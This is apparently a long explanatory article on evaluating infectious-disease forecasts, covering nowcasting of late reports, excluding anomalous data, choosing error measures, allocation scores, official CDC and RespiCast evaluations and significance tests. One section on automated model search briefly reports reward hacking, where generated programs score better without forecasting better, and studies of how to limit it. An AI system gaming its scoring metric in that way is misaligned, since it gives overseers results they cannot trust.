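A real-time forecaster can recover some of the advantage of final data by estimating how much the newest counts will grow. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting. The simplest method assumes that late reports will keep arriving at their usual pace. At the end of week 4, the hospitals in the example have this record of how each week's count grew:

| Week of admission | At the end of that week | One week later | Two weeks later |
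|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 115 | 120 |
| 3 | 110 | 130 | |
| 4 | 112 | | |

1. In the first week of waiting, the counts for weeks 1 to 3 grew from a total of 280 to 340, a factor of 1.214.
2. In the second, the counts for weeks 1 and 2 grew from 210 to 220, a factor of 1.048.
3. The estimate for week 3 is therefore 130 × 1.048 = 136.
4. The estimate for week 4 is 112 × 1.214 × 1.048 = 142.

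The corrected series of 100, 120, 136 and 142 is still rising, whereas the published series of 100, 120, 130 and 112 appears to have peaked. A persistence forecast starting from 142 misses week 5 by 18 admissions, compared with 48 when starting from 112. Anyone who had kept the old data versions could have gained most of the apparent benefit of hindsight when the forecast was made.

The estimate is uncertain because reporting delays vary. In this record, counts grew by a factor of 1.18 to 1.28 in the first week of waiting, which would put week 4 between 139 and 150. A forecaster who treats 142 as an exact count will make her prediction intervals too narrow. She can avoid this by drawing many plausible values for week 4, forecasting from each and combining the results.

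The method can fail around holidays. If Christmas delays more reports than usual and the first figure for week 4 is 84, the same factors give an estimate of 107, far below the final 140. Using delays from previous Christmases would help, but there are few of them, and staffing or reporting rules may have changed. These delays may be why a model that used final data did so well in late December.

A German system for severe acute respiratory infections handles delays by first estimating the incomplete counts and then giving the estimates to several forecasting models. It now forms the basis of an operational forecasting platform. Because the two steps are separate, the developers can improve the correction without rebuilding every model. They can also test whether a poor forecast began with a poor estimate of the present.

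Late reports leave more incomplete values in a daily series than in a weekly one. If counts take two weeks to become final, a weekly series has two incomplete values and a daily one has 14. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) presents daily forecasts of influenza and RSV admissions up to 28 days ahead, made in 20 rounds during the season. Its plots show each forecast beside the counts observed later.

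For daily data, a simple alternative to nowcasting is to discard the most recent days. This removes the least complete counts but lengthens the forecast horizon. If a team drops the last seven days, a forecast for 28 days from today must extend 35 days beyond the last count used. During fast growth, losing that week of data may reduce accuracy more than using an imperfect nowcast would.

### Excluding anomalies

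Forecasters cannot predict some errors in the counts or estimate them from the usual delays. A backlog of old cases released in one week can dominate an average error, as the arithmetic for RMSE and MAE showed, so evaluators often exclude such weeks. In their study of COVID-19 ensembles, Ray and colleagues removed 531 of 19,256 combinations of place, date and horizon (2.8%) because of reporting anomalies, and their conclusions about how the ensembles compared did not change.

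That is reassuring for comparisons between ensembles, which combine many of the same forecasts and so tend to make similar errors when the data are anomalous. It is weaker evidence for comparisons between very different models. An anomaly would affect two models' scores very differently if, as might happen, one followed every jump in the data and the other smoothed the jumps out.

A single bad count can affect many forecasts. If a team forecasts one to four weeks ahead every week, the bad count is the outcome for four of its forecasts and the latest available data for four more. If an evaluator removes only the first four, the forecasts that started from the bad count remain in the evaluation.

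There is a good case for treating forecasts of an anomalous count differently from forecasts made after receiving it. Nobody could have predicted that an office would release 1,000 old cases on a particular Tuesday, so scoring forecasts against that count is a poor test of their quality. But a forecaster who receives the inflated count can notice that it looks wrong and discount it. An agency that needs weekly forecasts benefits from that ability, so removing the later forecasts would hide a real difference between models. Reporting scores with and without these later forecasts shows how much they affect the comparison.

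Evaluators should set the rule for excluding data before they see any scores. Suppose two models are equally good, and the weekly differences between their scores are independent and normally distributed. Each model then has a 50% chance of the better average over 20 weeks. If an evaluator drops the two weeks in which her favourite did worst relative to its rival, the favourite's chance rises to almost 80%. She may honestly believe that both weeks were anomalous, since people look harder for faults in the data when a result disappoints them.

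Even when fixed in advance, a rule for excluding anomalous data can be a bad one. For example, a rule that removes every week in which the count doubles or halves will remove some backlogs, but also the start of a fast epidemic, when warnings matter most. A notice from the health agency, or a later correction that moves the cases to their proper dates, is better evidence of an anomaly. A large correction alone is a poor reason to exclude data, because ordinary late reporting also produces large corrections, and real-time forecasters have to cope with late reporting.

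Preparing the data can create new anomalies. Aygün and colleagues replaced missing admission counts with zeros so that the programs would run. A zero then means either that no COVID-19 patients were admitted or that nobody reported a count. A model that relies on the latest count will treat both as the sudden end of an outbreak. A separate marker for missing values allows both the model and the evaluator to distinguish the two cases.

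## Choosing measures for a comparison

The choice of score can change which model ranks first, even with clean data and a fair baseline. Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts*, showed this for the 2013–14 influenza season in the United States. They ran one epidemic model in six configurations. Each week, every configuration used the counts so far to predict the rest of the season. Tabataba and colleagues then scored eight features of the predicted curves, such as the size and week of the peak, with six measures of error.

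### Six methods ranked six ways

The table gives the ranks for one feature, peak size, in New England. The last two columns use the median of the percentage errors instead of the mean.

| Method | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | SMAPE | Median percentage error | Median symmetric percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
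| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Method 4 ranked first or tied for first on five of the six measures, and Method 6 beat it on the other, 0.899 to 0.896. The ranking of the other methods varied more between measures. Method 3 was second by MAE, but Method 6 was second by RMSE. Method 2 was fifth on four measures but second by median percentage error, which is not affected by the size of the largest errors.

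The ranks don't show whether the top-ranked method was accurate. Method 4 had a mean percentage error of 290%, so its average error was almost three times the size of the peak.

The best method also depended on which feature was being forecast. Method 4 was best for five of the eight features in New England, but it wasn't among the top three at predicting when cases would take off or how long they would stay high. Method 1 was the worst at predicting the size of the peak, yet for seven weeks of the season it was the best at predicting the peak week. Averaging the ranks over all features and ten regions hid these differences and left four methods almost tied, with average ranks between 2.58 and 2.72.

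This test covered one season and six versions of one model, but the ranking of unrelated models can also depend on the measure. Delphi, Carnegie Mellon University's forecasting group, reports in its *season summary 2025* that one influenza model had the best mean WIS, 9% below the hub ensemble's, while another had the best MAE, 5% below the ensemble's. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* compared 19 methods on three US waves. Ensembles that kept adjusting the weights of their member models showed clearer gains in WIS and coverage than in RMSE, so a comparison by RMSE alone could have missed their main benefit.

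### A measure for each question

For each of five common questions, the table lists a main score, a second measure that shows what the main score misses, and a data problem that could distort the answer.

| Question | Main score | Companion | Data fault to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many beds will a hospital need? | Quantile score at the level implied by the costs of spare and missing beds | Coverage in weeks of growth | Late reports that make the newest counts too low |
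| How high will the peak be? | WIS for the highest weekly count | Bias, by forecast date | A backlog that creates a false peak |
| When will the peak come? | Average error in weeks | Error in peak size | Noise or holiday delays that move the reported peak |
| Is an outbreak coming? | AUC within each region | False alarms per true alarm at the cut-off in use | More testing that pushes counts over the threshold |
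| Which model is best across regions? | Relative WIS, calculated for each region | Coverage, and the number of regions where the model beats the baseline | Regional differences in noise and reporting fraction |

If a hospital doesn't know its costs, WIS is a reasonable substitute for the quantile score.

Forecasters should predict the size of the peak as a separate target, and evaluators should split the scores by forecast date. Forecasts of peak size made after the peak has passed are easy to get right, so averaging them with earlier forecasts hides whether anyone predicted the peak in advance.

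### The week of the peak

Cases in the running example peak in week 5. Half and Shifted also peak in week 5, so their timing error is 0. Lag peaks one week late, and Capped has no single peak because it forecasts 50 cases for three weeks in a row. A comparison should report the error in peak size alongside the timing error, because Half predicts a peak of 50 cases instead of 100 and still has a timing error of 0.

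These forecasts look only one week ahead, so they give little notice of a peak. Lag peaks only after the real peak has appeared in the reports. A hospital planning for winter needs to know the peak week much earlier, and a model with good weekly scores may not predict it well. In *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season*, Schienle (2026) reports that forecasts were well calibrated overall and that most models beat simple benchmarks. But many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For severe acute respiratory infections, they predicted a downturn in late January, for example, when the real one came in mid-February.

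Noise can also move the reported peak. Suppose the expected number of reported cases is 100 in a region's true peak week and 95 in another week, with Poisson noise. The wrong week will have the higher count about 36% of the time. With 100 times as many cases, this would almost never happen. Peak timing also provides few data points for a comparison, because each region has only one main peak per season, and regions that share a national wave tend to have similar timing errors.

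A forecaster who is unsure of the peak week can give a probability for each week, and evaluators can score these probabilities with CRPS, measured in weeks instead of cases. CRPS penalizes probability placed far from the actual peak week more than probability placed near it. If the peak comes in week 5, a forecast that gives weeks 5 and 6 a 50% chance each scores 0.25, while one that splits the probability evenly between weeks 5 and 9 scores 1. A forecast that was certain of week 6 also scores 1.

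### Scores based on decisions

A forecast can be close to the count later observed and still lead to a poor decision. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* therefore presents a way to score forecasts by their consequences.

1. Define the loss that each possible action would cause under each outcome.
2. Find the action with the lowest expected loss if the forecast is right.
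3. When the outcome is known, score the forecast by the loss from that action.

Any score built this way is proper, because if a forecaster reports what she believes, step 2 selects the action she expects to be best.

The paper applies the method to dividing a fixed supply, such as ventilators, among several places. The loss is unmet need, the number of patients who go without. The best division makes the chance of a shortage equal everywhere. If a shortage were more likely in one place than in another, moving a ventilator to the first place would reduce the expected unmet need.

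In the paper's example, a forecast gives exponential distributions for the need in two places, with means of 1 and 4. The chance that need exceeds a supply of x is then exp(−x/mean), so making that chance equal in both places requires supplies in proportion to the means. Ten units are therefore split into 2 and 8. If the needs turn out to be 1 and 10, the second place is 2 units short. Someone who knew the needs in advance could have sent 1 and 9 and been only 1 unit short. The allocation score is the avoidable part of the shortage, here 2 − 1 = 1. With only five units, the split would be 1 and 4 and the shortage 6. No other split would have reduced that shortage, so the score would be 0.

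Doubling both means in a forecast doesn't change the split or the allocation score, which, like correlation, can't detect this error. An agency deciding how many ventilators to buy should therefore also look at WIS for the total need.

Allocation scores ranked models substantially differently from WIS on forecasts of US COVID-19 hospital admissions before and during the Omicron wave of January 2022. An agency that has to divide supplies between places therefore has good reason to calculate them. However, the decisions in this test were hypothetical, and the score assumes that a shortage is equally harmful everywhere and that unused supplies cost nothing. It also doesn't suit vaccine allocation, because vaccines change how many people fall ill.

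A simpler score is suitable when forecasts are used to shortlist places for action. Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models*, forecast cholera outbreaks in 403 health zones of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where response teams place supplies in a few high-risk zones in advance. The researchers therefore counted how many of the five zones with the highest predicted risk each week went on to have an outbreak. At a lead time of eight weeks, the average was 1.78 for a model based on past cases and population. Adding a numerical profile of each zone, which Google derived from web searches, maps and environmental data, raised the average to 2.10. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.273 to 0.290, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

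The surveillance records didn't distinguish weeks without a report from weeks without cases, so the researchers set both to zero. If a zone stopped reporting during an outbreak, a correct warning could count as a false alarm.

### Two official evaluations

For the 2025–26 influenza season, CDC scored forecasts mainly by relative WIS against a persistence baseline and also reported coverage. The ensemble ranked seventh of the 39 eligible models and was one of 12 that beat the baseline in every jurisdiction.

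Beating the baseline everywhere is a demanding test. The evaluation covered the 50 states, Washington, DC, and the nation as a whole. A model with an independent 98% chance of beating the baseline in each of these 52 locations would beat it in all of them only 35% of the time. One narrow loss in a small state is therefore weak evidence against a model, although officials in that state would want to know about it.

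CDC also requires teams to submit only 75% of the forecasts, so a team could skip six of the season's about 26 forecast weeks and still qualify. National admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending December 27, and a team could have skipped the whole period around that peak, when the ensemble's intervals failed. Scoring the weeks around the peak separately, and only for models that forecast all of them, would show which models forecast the turning points best.

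Europe's RespiCast hub used similar measures. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers ILI and ARI in 26 countries over the 2023/24 and 2024/25 winters. It reports WIS, absolute error and coverage, and compares the forecasts with a persistence baseline. The ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and forecasting rounds.

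This doesn't mean Europe's ensemble was better than CDC's. An ensemble's rank depends on how good the other models are, and the two hubs forecast different quantities. In the German evaluation, too, the ensemble was among the best forecasts but did not consistently outperform the individual models.

RespiCast's prediction intervals were fairly reliable overall but tended to be too narrow, especially in some countries. The ensemble also did relatively worse in some weeks. According to the evaluation, this was likely because fewer teams took part, the epidemic was changing, the data were noisier or reports were late.

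### When a computer searches for the best score

The choice of score matters even more when a computer searches for models automatically, because it can try thousands of programs and keep the one with the best score. Some programs score better without forecasting better, which computer scientists call reward hacking. Martinson and colleagues studied this by varying parts of Google's search system in controlled tests on past data, and found that optimising log-scale error prevented reward hacking.

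One reason may be how the measures weight regions. Suppose a program has a WIS of 100 in California and 5 in Wyoming, and a change to its code moves these scores to 94 and 10. The total falls from 105 to 104, so a search that minimises WIS in cases keeps the change, even though Wyoming's score is twice as bad. If the log-scale scores change by the same percentages, a search that minimises their total rejects the change unless California's log-scale score was at least 17 times Wyoming's beforehand.

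The log scale can be gamed in a different way. It gives small counts a lot of weight, so a search could improve its score by fine-tuning forecasts of one or two admissions, which matter little to a hospital. Google Research (2026) reports that its forecasts were at or near the top of public leaderboards for influenza and COVID-19, which ranked models by WIS on log-transformed counts. A good rank on the scale that the search optimised is weaker evidence about the size of errors in the number of beds, so a score on untransformed counts should accompany it.

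Martinson and colleagues also used an automated judge to check that the generated programs followed the scientific theories they were meant to implement. Accuracy scores don't measure this, because a program that is supposed to simulate transmission might just extend the recent trend and still score well.

A program can also win a search by luck, whatever scale is used to score it. Suppose 2,000 programs are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error of 3%. The program with the best score will look about 10% better than it is. Programs from the same search usually resemble one another, which reduces this bias, but a fair estimate still requires data that the search never used.

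Stopping each program's calibration too early can cause a similar problem. *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) describes an influenza experiment in which one search writes the programs and another calibrates each program's parameters to the data. If calibration stops too early, the scores don't reflect how well the programs can forecast, and the first search overfits to those scores. For example, it might keep a program that is quick to calibrate and discard one that would have been more accurate after longer calibration.

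### Testing whether a difference is real

One model may have a lower average score than another by luck, and the number of forecasts usually makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Comparing two models across 50 states and 26 weeks gives 1,300 score differences at each horizon, but these differences are not independent. An unexpected surge can affect many states at once, and a model that forecasts too low one week often does so again the next.

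Suppose the differences in any two states have a correlation of 0.3. The 50 states then provide as much information about the average as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) = 3.2 independent states. If the correlation between one week and the next is 0.5 and halves with each further week, the 26 weeks are equivalent to about 26/3 = 8.7 independent weeks. The 1,300 differences are then equivalent to only about 28 independent ones, so the standard error of the average is about seven times what a formula for independent data would give.

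The Diebold–Mariano test, which comes from economics, allows for correlation over time. Evaluators can handle correlation between regions by averaging over them first.

1. For each week, average the score difference over all regions.
2. Average these weekly differences over the T weeks to get D.
3. Estimate V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …), where γ₀ is the variance of the weekly differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k weeks apart.
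4. Calculate D / √(V/T). In a long series, a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

For example, suppose one model's WIS is 4 points lower on average over 26 weeks, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 8. If the weeks were independent, the test statistic would be −2.55, which is significant. A week-to-week correlation of 0.5 triples the variance of the average difference, so the statistic becomes −1.47, which is not significant.

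A block bootstrap gives an interval for the difference. The evaluator randomly draws blocks of consecutive weeks, with replacement, until she has a series as long as the original, then recalculates the average difference. She repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each week keeps all its regions, and the blocks preserve most of the correlation between neighbouring weeks. She should try several block lengths, because short blocks can lose too much of this correlation and very long ones leave too few blocks to draw from. Neither method can show how the models would perform in a season unlike those in the data.

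Muslim and colleagues used both methods on monthly dengue forecasts for 2,457 Mexican municipalities from January 2020 to August 2025. They compared TimesFM with and without Google's profiles of each place. Negative numbers mean the profiles helped.

| Horizon | Change in mean WIS | Diebold–Mariano p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.0051 | below 0.001 |
| 3 months | +0.0028 | 0.140 |
| 6 months | +0.0039 | 0.074 |

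The average improvement at one month is unlikely to be luck, since the 95% bootstrap interval was −0.0081 to −0.0027 and the result held with blocks of three, six and twelve months. But forecasts improved in only 47.6% of municipalities. The average still improved because gains in those places totalled 17.61 points, while losses elsewhere totalled 5.10. A national ministry could reasonably adopt the new version, but a single municipality should check its own result first.

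Muslim and colleagues also conclude that the profiles help most where dengue is actively spreading. They grouped the forecasts by the number of cases that followed, which favours this conclusion because a model that predicts more cases everywhere will tend to look better in months with many cases and worse in months with none. The three-month forecasts show this pattern. At one month, the profiles helped slightly even where no cases followed, so higher forecasts alone probably don't explain that gain. Grouping the forecasts by the latest case count available when each forecast was made would be a fairer test.

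For cholera, the researchers resampled whole weeks, which preserves the correlation between zones but treats the weeks as independent. At a lead time of eight weeks, the outcomes for neighbouring weeks overlap by seven weeks, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Resampling blocks of several consecutive weeks would have been safer.

Testing many models produces false findings. If 39 models were all exactly as good as the baseline, about two would still differ significantly from it at the 5% level. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. *Pathogen-Specific Temporal Coupling Between Outpatient Influenza-like Illness and Hospitalized Severe Acute Respiratory*, an analysis of 95 weeks of Chinese data, used this correction and a block bootstrap. Standard tests linked outpatient and hospital test results for 10 of 11 pathogens,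 but only six had the strongest support from the bootstrap and other checks. The study did not establish that outpatient data improved forecasts of the hospital results.

### What every comparison should report

A reader needs at least six things to judge a claim that one model is better than another:

- **Baseline:** how it works, and its score in the original units, so that readers can convert ratios back into cases.
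- **Data version:** the dates of the counts that the models used and of the counts that the evaluator scored them against.
- **Regional breakdown:** the scores for each region and horizon, including the regions where the model lost to the baseline.
- **Threshold:** the outbreak threshold and the alarm cut-off, and when the evaluator fixed them. If she chose either after seeing results, she should report every value she tried.
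- **Exclusions:** the weeks, regions and models left out, the rule for leaving them out, and the scores with and without them. The share of forecasts that each team submitted belongs here too.
- **Uncertainty of the score:** an interval for the difference between models, the block length behind it, and the number of models and measures tested.
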